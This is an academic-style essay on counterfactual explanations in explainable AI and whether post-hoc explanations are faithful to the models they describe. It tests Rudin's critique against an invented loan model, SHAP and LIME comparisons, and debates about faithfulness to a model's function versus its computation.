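# Counterfactual explanations and the charge that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful

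## Counterfactual explanations and the case against post-hoc explanation

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states a change to the facts that would have led to a different decision. For example, if a bank's software rejects a loan application, the explanation might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with a certain higher income. Counterfactual explanations belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. They are also *post-hoc* explanations, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the model is trained and they are not read directly from the model's structure.

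The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), a well-known critic of post-hoc explanations, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they misrepresent the models they describe. For important decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, she recommends using models that people can understand directly.

### The definition

The standard account of counterfactual explanations comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, an article on what European data protection law offers people who face automated decisions. In their example an applicant hears that the bank refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that with £45,000 it would have offered her one. Their general form, lightly reworded, is this:

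> The model returned score *p* because variables *V* had the values (*v*₁, *v*₂, …). If those values had instead been (*v*₁′, *v*₂′, …) and all other variables had stayed the same, the model would have returned score *p*′.

Many statements fit this form for any one decision. For Wachter and colleagues, the ideal statement changes the values as little as possible. They call this the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy that means, of all the situations with a different outcome, the one most like the actual situation. The case whose decision needs explaining is the *factual input*.

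The definition draws on the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows *p* only if she would stop believing *p* were it false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition by adding a second fact, *q*. If the person would not believe *p* were *q* false, then *q* explains the belief, whether or not it bears on the truth of *p*. For example, someone might trust an acquaintance because the acquaintance is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but is no evidence that the acquaintance deserves it. Similarly, a counterfactual explains a lending model's score without showing whether the applicant would have repaid.

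Researchers who speak of explaining an algorithm usually mean conveying its internal logic. A counterfactual deliberately leaves that logic out and describes how the decision depends on facts outside the algorithm. Wachter and colleagues doubt that a layperson could do much with the internal logic. They trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 units each, to predict law students' grades, and even that had 941 adjustable weights. The large networks of the time had more than ten million. An applicant can use a counterfactual about her income to understand the decision, contest it or do better next time without knowing any of the weights.

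A forerunner of the idea appeared in 2014, when Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose deletion changes a document's class, meaning that deleting only some of them does not. Their main case was software that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. The explanation for one page classed as adult content contained six words, including "welcome", which looked odd until they noticed that adult sites often open by welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age. The method could only remove words, so it had no obvious extension to quantities such as income.

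### A lending model, and some terms

The example throughout is a small invented model that a bank uses to decide on loans, with all amounts in thousands of euros. The model approves a loan if the applicant's debt is at most 20 and either her income is at least 40 or her savings are at least 15. Ana has debt of 12, income of 34 and savings of 9. Her debt is low enough, but her income and savings are both too low, so the model refuses her.

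The model would approve Ana's loan if her income rose to 40 and nothing else changed, so "With an income of 40 you would have got the loan" is a counterfactual explanation of her refusal. "With savings of 15 you would have got the loan" is another. The model's *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which its decision switches, and each of these changes takes Ana just across it.

Anyone who could see a rule this short would understand it, but Ana can't see it. Rudin uses *black box* for both a function too complicated for any human to understand and a function that its owner keeps secret. The bank's rule is the second kind. Rudin's real example of a secret function is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could understand COMPAS if the company published it.

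Most of the argument depends on three more terms. A *surrogate model* is a simpler model trained to imitate the black box, either on all inputs or only on those near a particular input. *Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, the outputs an explanation implies match the model's actual outputs. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents the way the model reaches its decisions. Authors differ on what faithfulness requires, and some use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably.

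### Rudin's three claims

According to Rudin, researchers in the field use "explanation" to mean a surrogate, which is a second model built to reproduce most of what the black box does. She makes three independent claims against surrogates.

Rudin's bluntest argument is that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model's output for every possible input would be the same function as the model, and since people can understand the explanation, nobody would need the original. So wherever a black box is really needed, any understandable surrogate must differ from it on some inputs. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. If nobody can tell which explanations are wrong, she argues, people cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the black box either.

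The argument is strongest against models that are too complicated to follow. If a model is only secret, like the bank's, an outsider who could submit enough test applications might work out the exact rule, and that explanation would have perfect fidelity. Rudin could readily accept this, since the bank would then have no reason to prefer its secret model to the published rule.

Ana's case also shows how a surrogate with 90% fidelity can mislead an applicant whose outcome it predicts correctly. The surrogate "approve if debt is at most 20 and income is at least 40" ignores savings, so it is wrong only for applicants with acceptable debt, income below 40 and savings of 15 or more. If they make up a tenth of all applicants, its fidelity is 90%. It correctly predicts that Ana will be refused. But she would conclude from it that saving more would not help, when saving another 6 was one of the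 two ways she could have got the loan.

Current methods fall short of perfect fidelity, some by more than others. The most familiar are *feature attributions*, which give each input feature a number for its share in the output. LIME and SHAP are the two best known. LIME runs the black box on many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP gives the features shares that add up to exactly the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how much of a model one can rebuild from such numbers. They used the explanations to estimate the typical effect of each value of a feature, added up the effects for new cases, and compared the totals with the black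 box's outputs. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the model's average output. Across 13 real datasets, SHAP scored about 0.80 and LIME 0.54.

Much of LIME's deficit comes from scale, and its score rises to 0.76 when each feature's effect is rescaled to fit. The test also adds up effects one feature at a time, so it cannot represent a rule like the bank's, in which extra savings help only applicants whose income is below 40. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from summarizing a whole model feature by feature, and that part is not evidence that SHAP's numbers for any single case are wrong.

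Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's position. They also measured how well each predictor sorts cases into the right class, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The black boxes averaged 0.917, a readable additive model trained directly on the data scored 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP scored 0.895. By these scores, one can keep the more accurate black box and still convey nearly as much as the readable model would have. Rudin would presumably reply that a model one can read is worth the loss of 0.017. She maintains that complicated models often have no significant advantage on structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records, and she points to a 2018 credit-scoring competition in which they had none. Selbæk and Hammer grant that the dispute also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions, which no fidelity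 score measures.

Rudin next argues that a surrogate can match the black box's outputs on every recorded case and still use different features. For example, an explanation of a model that predicts reoffending may cite race although the model itself uses age and criminal history. Something similar could happen at Ana's bank. Suppose that every past applicant who met the income or savings condition owned a home, and that none of the others did. The surrogate "approve if debt is at most 20 and the applicant owns a home" would then reproduce every decision in the bank's files, even though the bank's model has no information about homes. Testing the surrogate on more of the same files would not expose the fault, because the outputs already agree. Rudin therefore proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" and keeping the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model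 computes.

She also holds that an explanation can be correct and still leave out so much that it makes no sense. Her example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image on which a classifier's output depends. She prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both may be right about which pixels matter, but neither shows what the network does with them. Readers don't see this problem when researchers print only the map for the correct label. Ana would be in a similar position if the bank told her, truthfully, that her income and savings had counted against her, but not how much she needs of either or whether she needs both.

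*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes a recent version of the charge that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful. It starts from the observation that two nearly identical cases can receive very different explanations even when the model's prediction is the same for both. According to the paper, no better method could remove this instability, because it comes from approximating a complex function with a simpler surrogate.

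### Why counterfactuals look like an exception

Wachter and colleagues also criticize surrogates, for reasons close to Rudin's. In an appendix they draw a wavy curve that gives a score for each value of a single variable, and fit straight lines to it around one point, over narrower and wider ranges. Depending on the range, the line slopes up or down. Then they suppose that someone wants a score of −10 or lower. The line with the narrowest range predicts that score at a value of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. Two lines with middling ranges are flat and imply that only a score of 0 is possible. The widest predicts −10 near 0.9, which is the top of a local peak. A counterfactual search on the curve itself returns 2.15, where the true score is low enough. They do not claim that counterfactuals are better for every purpose, since someone who wants to know the slope at her own position cannot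 learn it from 2.15.

The search succeeds where the lines fail because it doesn't approximate the curve. Ana's counterfactual doesn't need an approximation either. To test "with an income of 40 you would have got the loan", someone with access to the bank's model enters debt 12, income 40 and savings 9, and checks whether the model approves the loan. If it does, the counterfactual is *valid*. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, concludes that counterfactual explanations are always truthful to the underlying model because they use its actual predictions, while other methods approximate its decision boundary. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) likewise write in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that valid counterfactuals have full local fidelity "by construction".

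Full fidelity does not settle Rudin's argument, which is about more than fidelity. Altmeyer and colleagues say that full fidelity is not enough for faithfulness either, since very different counterfactuals can all be valid for the same case. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may be insufficient where people need to understand how a system works. Rudin, who discusses counterfactuals in a short appendix, denies that they suffice for high-stakes decisions.

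Running the bank's model shows whether Ana would have got the loan with an income of 40. Ana may well also infer from the explanation that her income was the reason for the refusal, that no income below 40 would have been enough, and that she will get the loan if she reapplies next year with an income of 40. The question is how much of this the check on the model supports, and whether that is enough to exempt counterfactual explanations from Rudin's charge of unfaithfulness.

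## What a counterfactual states exactly

Suppose the bank writes to Ana: "We refused your loan because your income was 34. With an income of 40 we would have approved it." She could take four claims from these two sentences:

- Output claim: the model refuses her application as it stands and approves the same application with an income of 40.
- Minimality claim: no smaller change would have been enough.
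- Reason claim: her income is the reason for the refusal.
- Advice claim: if she earns 40 and applies again, she will get the loan.

The claims need very different evidence. Establishing the minimality claim requires ruling out every smaller change, not just testing a few. The reason claim is doubtful even in this simple case, because Ana's savings were also too low, and with savings of 15 her income of 34 would have been enough. The advice claim depends on events outside the model. If Ana borrows 10 to retrain for a better-paid job, her debt rises from 12 to 22, and the model will reject her even with an income of 40. For Wachter and colleagues, a counterfactual describes only what a system "believes". That is why people can state one without knowing how income, debt and repayment affect one another, and why it guarantees nothing about next year.

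Testing the output claim takes only two runs of the model, one on Ana's actual figures and one with her income changed to 40. Anyone with access to the bank's software can do this, but few counterfactuals about the rest of the world are so easy to test. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Counterfactual Explanations* opens with the example of a burned tongue, which would not have happened without a sip of hot coffee, and nobody can rerun that morning without the sip. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) likewise argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that the causes of a computer's decisions are easier to study than causes in nature, because one can change the inputs and watch the output. For Molnar, the method's main attraction is that if the inputs change as stated, the prediction changes as stated, with "no additional assumptions and no magic in the background".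 He thinks counterfactuals are less dangerous than LIME for this reason, since a user of LIME can't tell how far from the original case its simple model still holds.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argued that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the model, making the model unnecessary. This follows if the explanation implies an output for every possible input, as a surrogate does. Ana's output claim covers only two inputs, and many models agree on those two. The bank's rule refuses her at an income of 34 and approves her at 40. So do the rules "approve if income is at least 40" and "approve if income is at least 38 and debt at most 15". Knowing the output claim doesn't tell Ana which rule the bank uses, and the bank still needs its model to decide on the next applicant. But the claim is completely true, so the argument that explanations must be wrong doesn't apply to it.

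Rudin's worry that nobody can tell which explanations are wrong doesn't apply to counterfactuals either, because a bank can test each one before sending it and discard those that fail. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds the practical complaint of "double trouble", that developers who pair a black box with an explanation model have two models to troubleshoot. Software that searches for counterfactuals can also have bugs, but they can't falsify a claim about the model's output that has passed the test. At worst, the search finds nothing or returns a larger change than necessary.

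Other defenders of post-hoc explanation have answered Rudin by accepting that explanations are approximations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that scientific models also simplify and still help people understand, provided that users know where the simplification departs from the truth. It adds that a readable model is also only an approximation of the world. The dispute continues, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out the critics' case, including the charge that an explanation matches the model's reasoning only by chance, if at all.

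That proviso is hard to meet in a case like Ana's, because if she knew where the surrogate that ignores savings goes wrong, she would already know what it left out. The output claim doesn't need the proviso, because it matches the model exactly at the two inputs it covers.

A counterfactual avoids error by covering very little, and Rudin also objects to explanations that are correct but leave out too much. In her appendix on counterfactuals, she does not dispute that they are true. She describes them as changes that are sufficient, but not necessary, for a different prediction. She mainly objects that the bank can't know which change would be easiest for the applicant. She adds that counterfactuals share many of the other pitfalls she discusses, but doesn't say which.

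### "Because they are black"

Rudin's charge that an explanation can use different features from the model is harder to answer, because it can be true even when the two agree on every recorded case. In her reoffending example, age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." She thinks something like this happened when the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

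Stated as a counterfactual, the surrogate's rule is "if this person had been white, the model would have predicted no arrest". If the model receives race as an input but ignores it, changing the race while keeping age and criminal history the same leaves the prediction unchanged, so the counterfactual is not valid. If race is not an input, there is no entry to change, and the counterfactual cannot be tested on the model. In either case, changing race alone cannot produce a valid counterfactual.

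A valid counterfactual could still mention race misleadingly. If someone changes the person's race and also removes several prior arrests, the prediction may well switch only because of the arrests. Fernández-Loría and colleagues exclude such cases by defining an explanation as a set of features where changing all of them to chosen values changes the decision, but changing only some of them to those values does not. The example doesn't meet this definition, because removing the arrests alone would have changed the decision. Checking this takes one further run of the model for each smaller combination of changes, which means two runs for a counterfactual that changes two features and six for one that changes three. The condition is weaker than the minimality claim because it rules out superfluous features, but a smaller change to the same feature might still have been enough.

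Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, give a proof that makes Rudin's point precise and shows why a counterfactual test gets around it. They imagine a population in which two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal. The black box returns 1 when *x*₂ is at least 0, and the surrogate returns 1 when *x*₁ is at least 0. The two models agree on everyone, so the surrogate has perfect fidelity, yet they use different features. If both features are −1 for some person and we raise only *x*₁ to 1, the surrogate's output changes but the black box's does not. This one test distinguishes the models, which no amount of real data could do because the two features never differ in it. However, the test requires an input that does not occur in the real data, which creates other difficulties.

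Lakkaraju and Bastani also measured how badly a surrogate can mislead people. They built a bail model that used race and gender, and three surrogates that agreed with it on 97% to 99% of new cases. They showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of the surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model said yes. One surrogate left out race and gender and used earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students considered proper grounds, and 88% of those who saw it said yes. The groups had only about ten people each, but the gap is very large.

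The study did not test counterfactuals, though its conclusion mentions them as a possible remedy. The bail model's published rules show how one could have helped. One rule classes black men who pay no rent as risky. If no other rule applies to such a man, changing only his gender makes the model class him as not risky. This is a valid counterfactual, and it shows that the model uses gender, which the surrogate left out.

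Wachter and colleagues found a real case of this kind in their network for predicting law students' grades, which received race as an input. One black student had an entrance-test score of 28 and a below-average predicted grade. The closest counterfactual they found raised the score to 33.5 and changed the race to white, which made the predicted grade average. This is evidence that the network used race, because otherwise raising the score alone would have given the same prediction with a smaller change. But as they point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignored race. Their counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network produced all the predictions.

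### A comparison with SHAP

SHAP also works by running the black box on changed inputs, so it may seem to have the same advantage. The difference is that SHAP averages the results. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show what the averaging can hide with a system that has three yes-or-no features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. The system approves a case when its score is at least 1, and computes the score as

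> *A*₁ + *A*₂ + 10*A*₁*A*₃ + 10*A*₂*A*₃

For a case with all three features, the score is 22 and the system approves. To get the SHAP weights, one starts with all the features absent, adds them one at a time and records how much each raises the score. The increases depend on the order, so each feature's weight is its average increase over all six orders. *A*₃ adds 20 when it comes last, 10 when second and nothing when first, for an average of 10. The other two average 6 each, so *A*₃ has the largest weight.

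But *A*₃ never affects the decision, because the score is already at least 1 if either *A*₁ or *A*₂ is present, and *A*₃ adds nothing if both are absent. The only counterfactual explanation is that the system would have refused the case if *A*₁ and *A*₂ had both been absent.

Even when SHAP is applied to the decision instead of the score, its weights can fail to show which removals would reverse the decision. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues apply it this way, *A*₃ correctly gets a weight of 0, while *A*₁ and *A*₂ get 0.5 each. Reversing the decision here requires removing both *A*₁ and *A*₂. They then replace the scoring formula with *A*₁*A*₂, so that removing either feature reverses the decision, but the weights stay the same. A third formula also gives these weights, even though removing *A*₃ alone reverses the decision. *A*₃ still gets 0 because it raises the output when features are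 added in some orders and lowers it in others, and these effects cancel.

The same thing can happen to Ana. If we compare her with an applicant who has the same debt, an income of 40 and savings of 15, SHAP attributes her refusal equally to income and savings. It would do the same if the bank required both sufficient income and sufficient savings. But raising her income alone to 40 would get her the loan under the bank's actual rule, but not under this stricter one.

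Fernández-Loría and colleagues found similar patterns in three case studies, which used real data and simulated decisions. The first used 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. They trained a model to estimate each borrower's risk of default and refused everyone whose estimated risk was above 23%. For one refused applicant, they considered only the two features she could plausibly change, the loan amount and her income. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either to the average would have got her the loan. When they made the cutoff 2.5 percentage points stricter, she needed to change both, but the SHAP weights stayed at 0.5.

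In the second study, an advertiser used the pages that people had "liked" on Facebook to find users over 50, and wrongly targeted a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. When there are many features, SHAP has to estimate its weights from a sample. In five runs, only Paul McCartney's page was always among the top three. The top three stayed the same across runs only when the researchers took eight times as many samples. Their counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and returned the same answers every time. One answer was that the advertiser would not have targeted this user without the like for Paul McCartney. Removing just the like for Elvis Presley, Neil Young or Leonard Cohen would also have prevented the targeting.

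The third study concerned a veterans' charity deciding whom to ask for money. The charity's system multiplied one model's estimate of the chance of a donation by another model's estimate of the amount. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP weight in the model of the amount, which suggests that it counted against mailing that household. Yet it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of why the system chose the household.

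SHAP's numbers are averages, and none of this makes them false. Fernández-Loría and colleagues themselves say that such methods were not designed to explain decisions. The case studies also come from advocates of counterfactuals (Provost helped introduce the approach in 2014), and they do not test whether applicants or donors understood the explanations better. The small formulas are stronger evidence because anyone can check them by hand. They show that a person who knows the SHAP weights may still not know whether a given change would reverse the decision, which a counterfactual states directly.

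The answer depends on which change one tries. In the loan study, the researchers first replaced an applicant's figures with population averages and found six explanations for one refusal. One was that the loan was too large, and the other five combined a low income with something else. They then replaced each figure with the value they would expect from the applicant's other characteristics, and found only one explanation, that her income was $32,568 below the expected level. Both sets of explanations are true of the system.

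### Conditions for exactness

Only valid counterfactuals have the full fidelity that Altmeyer and colleagues attribute to counterfactuals. Making sure a counterfactual is valid requires some care about what the bank runs and what it reports.

The test has to cover the whole decision system. Before Ana's figures reach the model, the bank's software may convert monthly pay into annual income or fill in blanks, and afterwards it may compare the model's score with a cutoff. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress that a prediction is not yet a decision, since a lender may accept a fairly high risk of default if the interest rate is high enough. If the bank tests only the model that predicts default, it learns how changes to Ana's figures affect her predicted risk, but not whether they would get her the loan.

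The system also has to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Suppose the bank approves a few borderline applicants at random to learn how well they repay. If Ana's application with an income of 40 is borderline, one run that approves it doesn't show that she would have got the loan. The bank could at most tell her how likely approval would have been, and it would need many runs to estimate that.

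Rounding can make a true statement false. If the real income threshold were 40.4 and the bank's letter rounded it to 40, the model would refuse Ana at the income in the letter. The bank should test the figures it prints. Search methods create a related problem, because they usually aim at a target score and stop when they are close enough. Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give women in a diabetes dataset a risk score of 0.5. They reported that one woman would have scored 0.51 with an insulin level of 154.3, which is accurate because 0.51 is the score the search reached. But a search that starts below a cutoff of 0.5 and accepts anything within 0.01 could stop at 0.49, where the decision has not changed.

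Finally, the bank has to check the changed input on the model that made the decision, not on a surrogate or a newer version. Some methods propose changes that fail this check. Wachter and colleagues recommend computing counterfactuals when the decision is made, or keeping a copy of the model that made it.

Ana cannot do any of this herself. Molnar notes that the check requires only a way to submit inputs and see the outputs, so companies can allow it while keeping their model's code and data secret. But Rudin warns that the owner of a secret model may not allow even these queries. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies give applicants or independent auditors an interface for requesting counterfactuals, and perhaps for computing them. Without such an interface, Ana has to trust the bank when it says it ran the model.

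## Faithful to the model's outputs or to its computation

Once the bank has run its model on the figures in Ana's letter, it knows that the letter is right about the model's outputs. Rudin wants more than this, and recommends readable models because their explanations are "faithful to what the model actually computes". That phrase could refer to the model's *function*, meaning which output goes with which input, or to its *computation*, meaning the steps it takes from input to output.

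Rudin relies on both meanings. Her argument that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model is about outputs, because a second model that always gave the same outputs could replace the first even if it computed them differently. Her complaint that surrogates don't always try to mimic the model's calculations is about computation. But her example for that complaint, the surrogate that uses race, doesn't isolate computation, because the surrogate and the model agree on the people in the records but give different outputs for some other inputs.

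In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) seem to favor faithfulness to the computation, since for them a faithful explanation accurately represents "the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They also ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them, and find no standard answer in the literature. Altmeyer and colleagues instead use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with what the model has learned about the data. To see whether the computation matters apart from the outputs, we need two models that give the same output for every possible input but compute it differently.

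### Two programs, one refusal

Ben applies to Ana's bank with debt of 25, income of 34 and savings of 9. His debt is too high, and his income and savings are both too low. The bank's rule is the same as before, but a programmer could write it in at least two ways:

- Program A checks debt first. If it is above 20, the program refuses and stops. Otherwise it checks income and savings, and approves if either is high enough.
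- Program B checks income and savings first. If both are too low, the program refuses and stops. Otherwise it checks debt, and approves if it is at most 20.

Program A refuses Ben because of his debt, without reading his income or savings, while Program B refuses him because of his income and savings, without reading his debt. The two programs would give any applicant the same decision, so the same counterfactuals about the inputs are true of both. Under either program, Ben would have got the loan with debt of 20 and either income of 40 or savings of 15, but changing only one of his three figures would not have been enough.

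The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. Programs A and B are only weakly equivalent. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) applies these terms to people and machines.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report this assumption without endorsing it. If "reasoning process" means the steps, programs A and B are a counterexample. Under the assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains Ben's refusal differently for the two programs, but someone who cares about the steps would say that a method that gives the same explanation for both has missed something.

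Counterfactuals explain the decision identically whichever program the bank runs. Wachter and colleagues intended this when they set aside an algorithm's "internal state or logic" in favour of "a dependency on the external facts that led to that decision". Their standard form would have the bank tell Ben that it refused him because his debt was 25 and his income 34, and that it would have approved him with a debt of 20 and an income of 40. The second claim is true. But if the bank runs program A, the first is partly false, because the program never read his income, so his income did not lead to the refusal.

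### Causes that make no difference alone

Philosophers of causation have long worried about cases like Ben's. Under a simple test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, illustrate the test with Suzy, who throws a rock at a window. Her throw caused the window to shatter if the window would have stayed whole without the throw.

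The test fails when a second child, Billy, will throw his own rock only if Suzy doesn't. Suzy throws and her rock breaks the window, but the window would have broken without it because Billy would have thrown. Philosophers call it *pre-emption* when the actual cause stops a backup from producing the same effect. In program A, Ben's debt corresponds to Suzy's rock and his low income and savings correspond to Billy's, while in program B these roles are reversed.

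If both children throw and their rocks hit the window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, the breaking is *overdetermined*. Ben's refusal would be overdetermined in the same way under a third program that always completes both checks and refuses anyone who fails either. This program would have the same counterfactuals as the other two.

In all these cases the outcome depends on the two causes together. Ben's counterfactuals reflect this correctly, since each changes his debt along with something else. But he can't learn from them whether one check preempted the other or, if so, which one did.

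Work on causal models by Judea Pearl, James Woodward and others suggests solving this problem by holding fixed part of what actually happened. Billy did not throw. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the window survives. An engineer could do the same to program A. The check on income and savings never refused Ben, so the engineer disables it and lowers his debt to 20, and the program approves him. Raising his income instead would change nothing. In program B, the engineer would disable the debt check, and then raising Ben's income to 40 would be enough for him to be approved.

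Counterfactuals can identify the step responsible for a decision if they describe changes inside the program as well as changes to the application. Testing changes inside the program requires more access, because someone who can only submit applications and see the decisions cannot switch off one of the program's checks.

### The case for ignoring the steps

Some researchers think an explanation *should* be the same for programs A and B. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this requirement *implementation invariance*. They state it for feature attributions: if two networks give the same output for every input, a method must assign the same numbers to the features in both. Their example is a pair of small networks, which we can write as

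> *f* = max(0, max(0, *x*₁) − 1 − max(0, *x*₂))
>
> *g* = max(0, max(0, *x*₁ − 1) − max(0, *x*₂))

One network replaces a negative *x*₁ with 0 and then subtracts 1, while the other subtracts 1 first, but their outputs are always the same. For *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, both return 1. DeepLIFT, a method that traces the output back through a network's layers, nevertheless assigns the two features 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network and 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues' method, assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both. It adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along a straight line from a neutral input to the actual one.

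"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't refer to a network's internal workings. It also argues that training can reach different internal weights for the same function, depending on the random values it starts from, and that explanations should not depend on which weights it happens to reach. Ben could make a similar complaint if one branch of the bank ran program A and another ran program B, because the branches would treat him identically but give him different reasons.

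*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that the requirement extends easily beyond attribution. A counterfactual about the inputs always meets it, because whether the counterfactual is true depends only on the function. SHAP also meets it, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), so anyone who faults counterfactuals for missing the difference between programs A and B must also fault SHAP. However, Sundararajan and colleagues call the details they want to exclude "unimportant aspects of the models", and whether those details are unimportant is the point in dispute. They also concede in their conclusion that they have not addressed the logic a network uses.

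An applicant may find it more useful to know how the decision depends on his inputs than to know the steps the program took. Suppose the bank runs program A and tells Ben, accurately, that it refused him because his debt was above 20. He might pay off 5, apply again and get a second refusal, this time for his income and savings. If the bank had given him the counterfactual with debt of 20 and income of 40, he would have known that reducing his debt alone might not be enough.

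Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar view about when counterfactuals give a person grounds to demand that an institution revoke, or at least review, a decision. They think a job applicant has such grounds if she would have got an interview had she been of another race, with everything else the same, even if race was not the "primary reason" for her rejection. They also describe an applicant whose case has the same structure as Ben's. She would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but not as a white man. They count this joint dependence on race and gender as sufficient grounds too.

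Running the model only tests how its decision depends on entries in a record, and those entries may represent facts about a person poorly. Kasirzadeh and Smart imagine Nora, whose mortgage application an algorithm denies. They have no special objection to saying that she would have got the loan with an income of $60,000 instead of $40,000, but they object to "if Nora had not been Latina", which asks us to picture the same woman with only her race changed. They argue that this makes sense only if race is a biological attribute that one could exchange for another, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. The lender can still change the entry for race and find out exactly whether the decision changes, but the result doesn't necessarily describe how Nora would have fared in a life in which she was not Latina.

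### Understanding without the same algorithm

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc methods against what he calls the rationalization objection. The objection is that these methods explain a black box with a second model that works differently and sometimes disagrees with it, so they offer a rationalization and little real understanding. Fleisher describes how the second model "works differently" once as a difference in algorithm and once as a difference in function, the same ambiguity as in Rudin.

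Fleisher answers that understanding requires neither perfect fidelity nor an algorithm similar to the model's. He appeals to scientific models that help people understand despite being partly false, as do *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* and Sullivan (2024) in *SIDEs*. On the account he adopts, a person understands why something happened if she has information about the relevant causal patterns and can use it.

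Fleisher writes mainly about LIME. Only part of his defence is needed for counterfactuals, because a tested counterfactual doesn't disagree with the model. The weak point is his appeal to patterns, since Ben learns from one counterfactual only that one particular pair of changes would have worked, which is hardly a pattern. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) makes this complaint and argues that a satisfactory explanation must also include the causal equation that supports the counterfactuals. For Ben, that equation could be the bank's rule. But programs A and B share the rule, so he would learn more about the function from it but still nothing about the steps used to compute it.

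### What the steps add

The strongest demand that explanations match the steps of a model's computation comes from researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where they also go through the same stages. An explanation that gives the right outputs through the wrong algorithm therefore lacks explanatory faithfulness. To measure explanatory faithfulness, one compares the intermediate values that the explanation implies at each layer of the network with the values the network produces.

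They want this so that they can predict how a network will handle data it has not seen. Strictly, the difference between programs A and B doesn't help with that, because the programs agree on all applicants, and anyone who knows the function can already predict every decision. But a few test runs reveal very little of a function. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model and a proposed account of its workings can agree on one input and be vastly different functions otherwise. Reading either of the bank's programs takes a minute and shows what the decision would be for every possible applicant. For prediction, then, knowing the steps is valuable mainly as a way to learn the function.

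That approach may not work for a large network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize well. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that even a model's supposed readability is only a claim until someone tests it. For example, researchers had treated attention mechanisms, which weight the parts of a text that a network draws on, as readable by design, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful.

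Auditors can also find many faults without seeing the program's steps. In a case Fleisher recounts, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME exposed this by obscuring parts of a picture and observing the output, which is a test of the function. Other faults are harder to find this way. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank denies her a mortgage because its system has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about the ratio would alert her, since she could see that her true ratio was already low enough, but the bank might send her one about something else. Outputs also can't show an auditor whether the bank reads applicants' savings unnecessarily, as program B does with Ben's and program A does not.

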